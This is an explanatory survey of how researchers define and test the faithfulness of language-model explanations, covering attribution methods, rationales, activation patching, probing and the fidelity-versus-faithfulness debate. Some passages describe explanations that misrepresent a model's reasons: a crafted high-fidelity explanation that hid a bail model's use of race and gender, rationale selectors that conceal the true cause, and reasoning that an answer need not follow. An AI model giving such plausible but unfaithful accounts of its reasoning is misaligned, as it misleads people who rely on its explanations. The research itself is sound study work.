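# Faithful explanation of language models: how surveys and studies have defined and tested faithfulness

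## Language-model explanations: forms and methods

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes an output, such as a label for a review, the answer to a question or the next word of a sentence. An explanation of a language model is an account of why it gave a particular output. It can be a set of scores on the input words, a text or a description of the network's internal parts. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and from fidelity, which is how well an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's outputs.

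### Why the output does not reveal the reasons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then transform these vectors one after another. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a given input. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Finally, the network computes a logit, or raw score, for each possible output, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Encoder models such as BERT process the whole text at once and are well suited to classification. Decoder models such as GPT-4 produce text one token at a time, but they can also be used for classification by comparing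 their logits for, say, "great" and "terrible" as the next word.

Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but it is much harder to say what they stand for. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a person can read each node of a decision tree as a rule, but not a node or layer of a neural network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found the same difficulty at every level, from the individual dimensions of a word's vector to the way the network combines them into a decision. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, attribute the opacity of current models to their number of parameters, the extent of their training data and their complex architecture.

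Lyu and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of explanation with a two-sentence film review, "This movie is great. I love it.", which a classifier correctly labels positive. The classifier may depend on "great", on "love", on either of them, or on something that no human reader would count as a reason. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examines a case of the last kind, a film-review classifier that had learned a shortcut based on actors' names.

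### Scores on the words

A feature attribution gives each token a score for its importance to the output. The cheapest scores to obtain are already inside the network. For each position $j$, an attention head computes a weighted average over all positions,

$$y_j = \sum_i a_{ij} f(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $f$ is a learned transformation and the $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. A BERT classifier takes its label from the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. Lyu and colleagues plot the weights from that token to all the others in the second-to-last of the model's 12 layers, and among the ordinary words "great" and "love" have the highest averages. It is tempting to read these weights as importance. But they apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed with information from the neighbouring words, so a high weight at the position of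 "great" is not simply a weight on the word "great".

Gradient methods score each input number by the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is its coefficient $w_i$. Many people would want the contribution $w_i x_i$ instead, so a common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. Both versions can miss an input's effect where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a toy network with one input, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is the gradient times the input, even though only $x$ could have produced the output.

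Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the toy network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. For text, the baseline can replace each token with a vector of zeros. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so if the model gave the film review a probability of 0.98 for positive and the baseline 0.50, the tokens' scores would sum to 0.48. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

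Leave-one-out measures a word's importance without calculus, by deleting the word. Li and colleagues applied it to film reviews. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label when a word is deleted, averaged over the test examples that contain it. For example, if deleting "great" lowered the probability of the correct label, positive, from 0.98 to 0.80, the log-likelihood would go from about −0.02 to −0.22, a relative change of about 10. In the best of their three networks, "wonderful" scored 9.5 and "love" only 1.7. Some words had negative scores, which means that the network did better without them, such as "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

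Leave-one-out fails when words are redundant, as they may well be in the running example. Suppose either "great" or "love" is enough to raise the probability of positive to 0.95, and with neither it is 0.50. Deleting just one of them then leaves the probability unchanged, so both words score zero.

LIME and SHAP deal with this by deleting words in combination. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many copies of the review with random words missing and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. It then fits a linear model $g$, with one coefficient per word, to those outputs. The fit minimises

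$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ lists which words are present and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. The explanation is the list of coefficients, here presumably large positive ones for "great" and "love" and little else.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the words and the payout is the model's output. Word $i$ receives

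$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all words and $S$ runs over the subsets without $i$. The formula amounts to adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds when its turn comes. In the example with two interchangeable words, whichever comes first adds 0.45 and the other adds nothing, so each ends up with 0.225. Since most models cannot take an input with holes in it, SHAP defines $f(S)$ as the average output over inputs that agree with the review on the words in $S$. The seven words of the review have 128 subsets and each further word doubles the number, so practical versions rely on sampling and approximation.

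LIME and Shapley values are closely related. An unweighted linear fit to the four versions of the example (with both words, either one alone, or neither) also gives each word a score of 0.225, but it predicts an impossible probability of 1.06 for the full review. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weighting does not generally make the scores add up to the model's output, and that a different weighting makes the same regression compute Shapley values.

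### Selected words and written reasons

A rationale drops the scores and simply picks out a subset of the words as the basis of the output. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train two networks together for this purpose. A generator marks each word as kept ($z_t = 1$) or dropped ($z_t = 0$), and an encoder predicts the label $y$ from the kept words alone. Training minimises

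$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

which penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered selections. Nobody tells the generator which words are the right ones. From a beer review with five stars for appearance, the rationale is the phrase about "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A later design, in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), lets the user set a target for how much of the text the first network selects. On the film review the penalty on length has an odd effect. If "great" suffices for the prediction, the cheapest rationale is "great" alone, and the absence of "love" tells a reader nothing about what another classifier would do with the full text.

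An explanation can also be new text. For the film review, it might state that "great" and "love" show the writer's approval. Some systems predict the label first and then write a justification. Others write the explanation first and pass only that text to the predictor, so the label has to be based on it. A third kind produces both together, as a decoder model does when prompted for a label and a reason, generating them in a single stream of tokens. Reasoning that comes before the answer is called chain of thought. Lyu and colleagues note that in a single stream, the answer need not follow from the reasoning.

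### Circuits

All of these explanations either concern the input or are expressed in words, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to establish which internal parts compute what. Li and colleagues already used a simple form of ablation, setting single internal dimensions to zero to measure their importance. But an activation carries many pieces of information at once (for example, that the text is English, that it concerns a film, and that the writer liked it), and zeroing it destroys all of them.

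Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, sets it out as two prompts and three runs of the model. Applied to the running example, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "This movie is great. I love it." and save its activations.
2. Run it on a close counterpart, "This movie is awful. I hate it.", and note the output.
3. Run it on the counterpart again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one position, with the saved value.

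If the third output moves towards positive, the overwritten activation carries information that separates the two reviews. Researchers usually measure the output by the difference between the logits for the two answers, and they repeat the third run for each part of the network they want to test. Both texts are English film reviews, so overwriting parts that register only the language or the topic does not shift the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the positive run into the negative one shows which activations are enough to restore the positive answer, while copying the other way shows which ones are necessary for it.

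Such a search produces a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out the behaviour. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found one for a near-copy of the running example. They gave GPT-2 small, an early decoder model, short reviews with one adjective and one verb, both positive or both negative, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." Each review was followed by the unfinished line "Conclusion: This movie is", and they examined how the model completed it. Their circuit has nine attention heads, which identify the adjective and the verb, write their sentiment to the position of the last "movie", and then read from all three positions to produce the next word. The second step is surprising because "movie" has no sentiment of its own, and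 a list of important input words would not have revealed it. In the classifier with the actor shortcut, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* traces the effect to the first MLP and a few attention heads that act directly on the label.

### How surveys sort the methods

Surveys classify explanations partly by when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, such as gradients, LIME or patching, applied after the model has given its output. A built-in explanation comes from the model itself along with the prediction, as in the two-network rationale. Explanations that a model writes in words do not fit well into either category. When a model states its reason after its answer, the same network produces both, but the answer does not depend on the reason, and Lyu and colleagues liken this to post-hoc explanation. Palikhe and colleagues put explanations that a model gives in response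 to its prompt in a separate category, called prompt-time.

Explanation methods also differ in the access to the model they need. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs, so a black-box method such as LIME works on a model whose internals are secret. White-box methods need the model's activations, weights or gradients.

The last distinction is scope. A local explanation concerns one output, so the LIME coefficients for this review do not explain the output for the next one. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general. Circuits fall somewhere between the two, because patching results hold for the kind of prompts tested, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against extending them further.

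### What a model encodes and what it uses

Researchers use probes to test whether information is present in a model, but finding it there is easily mistaken for evidence that the model acts on it. They freeze the model, collect its activations for many sentences and train a small separate classifier to predict some property of the sentences from those activations. A probe might well recover from the film review's activations that its verbs are in the present tense, but this would not show that tense affects the label.

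In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a task that tense could not help them solve. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense (69,652 pairs for training). Probes on the resulting models still recovered tense from new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. The range was 80 to 83 percent for models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

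Much of this information came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. When the vectors were random at the start, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, still above chance and about the same as for the ordinary models. In an artificial version of the task, a probe could even detect a letter that the researchers had scattered at random through half the strings. These networks were small and not transformers, so the figures may not apply to current models. Even so, one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. Ravichander and colleagues add that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

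To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to change that information and observe the output. Tigges and colleagues found a single direction in activation space that separates positive from negative words, which showed that the models encode sentiment but not that they use it. When the researchers removed that direction while a model classified real film reviews, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy.

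## Definitions of faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Researchers broadly agree that a faithful explanation must reflect what the model uses, not just what it encodes. They have had more trouble distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility and fidelity, partly because of the terms' history.

### Where the words came from

Later work often takes its definition of faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). They believe that the term "faithful interpretability" originated in *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a 1985 book by Harrington and colleagues. That book is about mathematical logic, where interpretation is a relation between formal theories. One theory interprets another if some translation turns every theorem of the second into a theorem of the first, and the interpretation is faithful if the translation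 never turns a non-theorem of the second into a theorem of the first. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018), a logic paper, uses "faithful" in this sense when discussing a theorem of Friedman's. Lyu and colleagues repeat this attribution to the 1985 book in their survey, but the logical sense doesn't involve a trained model or reasons for its output, so the shared word is probably a coincidence.

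The LIME paper was an early and influential use of these terms in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues required explanations to have "local fidelity", meaning that they must correspond to how the model behaves near the input. They used "locally faithful" for the same property and measured unfaithfulness by the weighted squared error that LIME minimises, so both terms described how well an explanation matches the model's outputs. They also noted that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

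Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, still treated "high-fidelity" and "faithful" as synonyms, but drew a distinction that later authors kept. A descriptive explanation has the highest fidelity its format allows, while a persuasive explanation is less faithful so that it suits the user's expectations and knowledge. Herman counted even simplification as persuasion, such as cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can follow it. He worried that if users understand a task poorly, explanations will at some point score better in tests with those users by resembling their poor understanding, even as the explanations become less faithful.

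Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, defined fidelity as the extent to which an interpretable model accurately imitates a black box. It is computed like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the correct answers, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to a model that is usually wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from both plausibility and fidelity. They used "faithfulness" only for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and treated fidelity as one way to test this when the explanation is itself a model. They complained that researchers also used "trustworthy", "descriptive", "transparent" and "accountable" for roughly the same property, and that many never stated which property they were evaluating.

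The older usage of "fidelity" survives alongside others, so readers have to check a paper's formula to find out what the word means there. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats faithfulness and fidelity as one property and, where an explanation can simulate the model, measures it by the total difference between their outputs. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses it to mean alignment with the model's internal workings, which is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) makes fidelity a component of faithfulness.

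### High fidelity with the wrong reasons

For a model $B$ and an explanation $E$ that can itself label inputs, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\bigl[\ell(E(x), B(x))\bigr],$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs. In the simplest version $\ell$ is 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they agree, so fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same label.

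Suppose a film-review classifier labels a review positive whenever it mentions a particular popular actor, and negative otherwise. Someone explains the classifier with a short rule list that labels a review positive if it contains "great" or "love", and negative otherwise. They compare the two on 100 reviews, 50 of which mention the actor. Because the actor appears in well-liked films, 48 of those 50 reviews also contain "great" or "love". Only 3 of the other 50 do. The rule list agrees with the classifier on 48 + 47 = 95 reviews, so its fidelity is 95 percent. Its faithfulness is very low, since the classifier doesn't use either word.

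A different set of inputs would have exposed this. Removing the actor's name from the 50 reviews that mention it and adding it to the other 50 changes the classifier's label on all 100 reviews but none of the rule list's labels, so agreement falls from 95 reviews to 5. Fidelity therefore always depends on the input distribution $p(x)$, and it reveals more about the model's reasons when the inputs vary one feature at a time. LIME partly avoids this problem because it compares outputs on copies of the review with random words removed, and some of those copies lack the actor's name.

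Lakkaraju and Bastani built a real case of this kind from the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their "black box" was a readable set of rules that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They wrote an explanation that used earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender, and it matched the black box on 98.2 percent of held-out cases. In the main study, 41 of the 47 law students they recruited each saw either the true rules or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the true rules, 9.1 percent said yes, against 88 percent of those who saw the misleading explanation, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were only correlational. With about ten students in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap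 is very large.

Their mathematical example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal. The model outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$. The model and the explanation agree on every input that occurs, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation uses the wrong feature.

The mistake can also make a model look worse than it is. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and may well not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin prefers to call such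 approximations "summaries of predictions", which would at least stop people from reading them as accounts of what the model computes.

### Why people cannot rate faithfulness

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse, as Lyu and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. A list of the features that people say matter most when they label a review themselves would be a perfectly plausible explanation of the model, but it would have nothing to do with the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes another possibility. When one network describes activations in text and another reconstructs the activations from that text, the text could become a code that preserves the information but that no person can read.

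Most explanations lie between these extremes, where a person's reaction is hard to interpret. If an explanation gives the highest scores in a review to "the" and "a", it looks bad. It may be unfaithful, or it may accurately describe a model that has learned to rely on those words. The reader can't tell which from the explanation alone. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that anyone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

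The same objection applies to human-agreement scores, which compare an explanation with the words that human annotators marked as important. Suppose the classifier that depends on the actor's name is given a review that mentions the actor and also contains "great" and "love". Annotators mark "great" and "love", so an explanation that names those two words gets a perfect score and one that names the actor gets zero, although only the second is faithful. Lyu and colleagues conclude that such scores measure only plausibility. They would measure faithfulness only if models reasoned as people do, and then there would be little need to explain the models.

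Measuring whether an explanation helps people do their work, rather than asking their opinion of it, still does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional heat-map, which colours each word of a text by its supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is correct and make better decisions. If the model is right 80 percent of the time on a task with two possible answers, a user who reverses every answer that comes with highlighted punctuation will be right every time. But because the highlights are random, the user has learned nothing about what the model relied on.

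No real system would detect its own errors so reliably, but any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. Displaying the model's confidence could help users in much the same way without explaining anything. Jacovi and Goldberg do not dispute that such a system is useful, only that its usefulness is evidence of faithfulness.

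Confusing the two properties matters most where someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, because it gives the judge confidence in reasons that the model did not have. Their guidelines for testing faithfulness follow largely from these arguments:

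1. State which property the test measures, and choose a method that suits it.
2. Keep human judgements of an explanation's quality out of the test.
3. Keep human-provided correct labels out as well, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as readily as its successes.
4. Do not accept that a model is "inherently interpretable" until its explanations have passed the same tests as post-hoc ones.
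5. Do not infer faithfulness from how well users perform with the explanation.

The fourth guideline is a reply to Rudin, who argues that people should replace black boxes with interpretable models whose explanations are faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers once regarded attention as inherently interpretable, and that later work cast doubt on that view. Lyu and colleagues consider the first three guidelines the most important and the most often ignored.

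### The assumptions behind the tests

These guidelines mostly rule out certain tests. Specifying what a test of faithfulness should look for requires an account of what a reasoning process is and when two of them are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed account, and researchers were instead testing for whatever properties they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the tests by their underlying assumptions and left open whether those assumptions were true.

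The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models with identical predictions differently, so researchers can test a method by looking for such pairs. The assumption also supports the fidelity test, in which an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Where the explanation does not produce decisions itself, people can try to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.

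The two tests depend on different halves of the "if and only if". A fixed model that goes through the same process on the same input gives the same output. An explanation that leads to a different output must therefore describe a different process, which is why low fidelity is good evidence against faithfulness. The counterexample test depends on the converse, that the same predictions imply the same process, as does inferring high faithfulness from high fidelity. Lyu and colleagues reject the converse, using sorting as an example. One algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbouring items and another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, but both return the same list for every input. It would be odd to require the same explanation for both. Causal abstraction, which formally defines when an algorithm describes a network, avoids this problem by comparing how the algorithm and the network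 respond to interventions on their internal steps.

Under the *prediction assumption*, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. For example, if changing "movie" to "film" in "This movie is great. I love it." leaves the label the same, the explanation's scores for the other words should hardly change. Lyu and colleagues object that a model may recognise a cat by its body shape in one photograph and by its ears in another that differs only in fur length. An explanation that changed between the two photographs would then be correct. Text adds a further problem because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and two synonyms may have quite different vectors inside the model. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise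 against using stability to measure faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

The final assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly decline to endorse, is the *linearity assumption*. It holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent of each other. This assumption is used to justify tests that remove words. If an explanation ranks the words correctly, removing the top ones should change the output a lot and removing the bottom ones should change it very little. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based on this idea.

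Words do not contribute independently even in the earlier example of two interchangeable words. Removing "great" leaves the model's score unchanged while "love" is present, but lowers it by 0.45 once "love" is gone. No single number can therefore describe the contribution of "great", so no heat-map can show it correctly, however good the method. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that heat-maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances".

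### Must every explanation fail somewhere?

When Jacovi and Goldberg wrote, researchers mostly used these assumptions to refute methods, declaring a method unfaithful if they found a case that violated an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive because they thought every method would eventually fail. They argued that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. By the pigeonhole principle, the explanation must then deviate from the reasoning on some inputs. Rudin makes a similar argument about fidelity. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

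The pigeonhole argument shows that short explanations must be incomplete, but not that they must be inaccurate. The seven-word review has 128 possible rationales, and a classifier could process it in far more than 128 ways, so some different processes must share a rationale. That rationale may still be true of each of them. For example, two classifiers might both depend only on "great" and "love", one by adding up a score for each word and the other by checking whether either is present. Saying that each classifier depended on "great" and "love" omits this difference but is accurate. Short explanations would have to be inaccurate only if a faithful explanation had to determine the entire process, a standard that only a full description of the model would meet.

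Rudin's argument has a different gap. After training, a network with millions of weights might compute exactly the rule "positive if the actor's name appears". The rule would match the network on every input and be much shorter. Rudin answers that such a network would count as interpretable and that one could discard it and keep the rule. The advice is sensible, but in giving it Rudin concedes that a perfect explanation can exist.

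It is still reasonable to expect that a short explanation of a real model will not match the model's behavior everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg cite studies in which current networks behave pathologically because the boundary between one output and another is so irregular, and a short explanation is unlikely to follow such a boundary throughout. Their practical conclusion does not depend on the pigeonhole principle, because a counterexample shows only that a method fails at least once, and someone deciding whether to use it needs to know how often and where it fails.

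They therefore propose to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". One option is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. Another is to grade it by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that a user could trust the explanation of one decision even if the method fails on other inputs.

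Other papers, including *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, have adopted the graded view, but Jacovi and Goldberg left the scale for others to define. A faithfulness of 0.8 could mean that the explanations are right for 80 percent of inputs, or that each explanation captures 80 percent of what mattered. The difference matters to the judge in the bail example, because in the first case a fifth of the explanations are wrong and nothing shows which ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses the 2020 definition and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the 2020 framework under-specifies the operational details, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes the gap to the requirement itself,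 since accuracy can only be assessed against a definite claim.

### What readers take an explanation to claim

Readers have to infer what a highlighted word is meant to explain, and they may infer the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined this problem in two-network rationales, where a selector picks out words and a predictor assigns the label from those words alone. Researchers generally accepted such rationales as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else, but Jacovi and Goldberg showed that they can still be useless.

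One way is for the selector to choose the label itself and encode it in the positions of the words it keeps, such as words from the beginning of the text for positive and from the end for negative. The predictor could then read the label from the positions and ignore the words. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict the systems' decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier reached 69 percent accuracy for the system of Lei and colleagues and 54 percent for a later one that trains its two networks separately. This does not prove that the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

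The selector's output can also hide the real reason for a label. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and infers from that word that the review is negative. But it was trained to imitate rationales written by people, who would not cite the country as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The predictor receives only that word and labels the review negative. The rationale is faithful by the usual standard, but anyone who reads it will misunderstand how the system reached its label.

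Jacovi and Goldberg base their diagnosis on social science, where an explanation of behaviour has two parts. Causal attribution identifies what led to what, and social attribution adds an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". Faithfulness in the usual sense covers only the causal part, and people infer the intention themselves. When shown highlighted words, they tend to assume that the words are either a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or evidence, chosen afterwards to support it. If the selector and predictor both learn from the task, neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model behaves as people assume it does.

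The new definition also explains a puzzle about neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling small networks with descriptive names into a sequence. The sequence exactly records the computation, but other researchers had called it unfaithful when a module did something other than its name suggested. Under the new definition, the sequence is an accurate causal chain with misleading module names.

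Jacovi and Goldberg propose a new order for producing highlights, in which the predictor labels the full text before the selector picks out some words. The system then verifies that the predictor gives the same label when it receives only those words. The highlighted words are now what a reader would expect evidence to be, because they are chosen after the decision and are sufficient for the same label. The new order also avoids a loss of accuracy. On IMDB, three systems that selected first made between 13 and 22 percent more errors than comparable classifiers that read the full text.

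The proposed definition takes the reader into account but does not require plausibility. If the system highlighted "Iran", the explanation could be aligned even if most people thought the word a terrible reason for a negative label. Jacovi and Goldberg want readers to be able to recognize a bad reason and object to it. They consider pursuing plausibility an ethical problem, since a system designed to convince people will also tend to justify its mistakes.

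However, the verification step does not fully solve this problem, because it is only a fidelity test on a single input, checking that two outputs agree. A predictor could label the full review negative because of "Iran" and also label the lone word "disappointed" negative. "Disappointed" would then pass the check, and the reader would still not learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not contain all the evidence the predictor considered. Their method guarantees that the highlighted words would have been enough for the prediction, but not that they were the reason for it.

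*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats alignment as a property of interpretations, not evidence, because evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. For example, an attention weight of 0.3 is a number that the network computed. Only an interpretation of that number, such as "the model relied on this word", can be misaligned.

### Faithfulness to a source text

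Research on text generation has long used "faithful" in another sense, calling a summary or translation faithful if the source text supports what it states. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that many researchers confuse this sense with faithfulness to the model's reasoning. They cite a survey of hallucination (the production of false or unsupported content) that counts text as unfaithful if it diverges from the user's input or contradicts itself. But text that is consistent with itself may still give an inaccurate account of how the model reached its output.

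An explanation can be faithful in one of these two senses and unfaithful in the other. Suppose a model misreads a review as praise for a famous director, whom the review never mentions, and labels it positive for that reason. The explanation "positive, because the review praises the director" is faithful to the model's reasoning but not to the review. If the reviewer did love the film and the model gave that as its reason instead, the explanation would be faithful to the review but not to the model's reasoning.

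Faithfulness is also confused with correctness. Wang and colleagues list one measure of chain-of-thought faithfulness that counts the reasoning as faithful when it and the answer are either both correct or both incorrect. This measure depends on correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg's third guideline excludes. It would also count the reasoning as faithful if a model wrote out a valid argument but reached the right answer in some other way.

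## What the surveys reviewed and concluded

Researchers have not agreed on what faithfulness requires, so they have tested it in many ways, and several groups have surveyed the results. The most thorough survey of faithfulness is *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, which covers more than 110 explanation methods. Lyu and colleagues posted it in 2022 and published it in *Computational Linguistics* in 2024.

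### Five families of methods

Lyu and colleagues included only methods that try to explain why a model gives an output, and left out probing and other research on what models encode. They examined the reasoning behind each method and the evidence that its inventors and later researchers had reported, but ran no experiments, because they would have had to choose one test of faithfulness and none was generally accepted. They sorted the methods into five families by how each produces its explanations.

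| Family | What it offers for "This movie is great. I love it." | Conclusion about faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based methods | Training examples that the model represents in a similar way, such as "The movie is awesome" | Faithfulness is not their main aim, and researchers rarely test it |
| Analysis of internal structures | Attention weights or neuron activations, such as high weights on "great" and "love" | Raw attention weights face strong criticism, but newer ways of using attention are promising |
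| Backpropagation-based methods | Word scores computed backwards from the output, such as gradients | Faithfulness is the aim, but several methods have known failures, some of which later variants fix |
| Counterfactual intervention | The change in the output after deleting or replacing "great" | The basis in causal reasoning is sound, and replacing a word is more likely to be faithful than deleting it |
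| Self-explanatory models | An explanation from the model itself, such as a sentence that cites "great" and "love" | Designers often claim that faithfulness is built in, but many models fall short |

Counterfactual intervention includes leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP, which alter the input, as well as experiments that alter single neurons. Lyu and colleagues introduced their scheme partly because older ones mixed up different properties. Some listed example-based, local and global explanations as three separate classes, although an example-based explanation can also be local. Researchers also used "saliency method" to mean a gradient method, but the term only describes importance scores on input features, and all five families include methods that produce them.

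Lyu and colleagues decline to say which family of methods is the most faithful, because the methods within each family differ too much. They recommend methods that are designed to be faithful and have passed tests of faithfulness.

### Missing and unsuitable tests

The second condition rules out many methods, because Lyu and colleagues found no test of faithfulness for them. Often the inventors had assessed plausibility instead. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient scores from several slightly altered copies of an input. Its inventors wanted to remove visual noise from image heatmaps, and they judged the results by how readable they looked. Lyu and colleagues point out that the noise may have come from the network's reasoning, in which case removing it would have made the explanation less faithful. The original evidence for leave-one-out was also a set of examples for readers to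 judge.

Some methods rest on mathematical arguments that had not been properly tested in practice. Shapley values are provably faithful near the input, but SHAP only approximates them, and Lyu and colleagues found no experiment testing whether the approximation keeps this property. Some researchers have called influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a given training example had been missing, "inherently faithful", but the evidence for language models was a qualitative check without a baseline. Later research found that the estimate's accuracy varies a lot with the network's design, depth and width, and with the example.

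Methods that intervene inside the network also often lacked tests of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues describe four studies that altered neurons to find out which mattered for a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Only one of the four reported a test of faithfulness.

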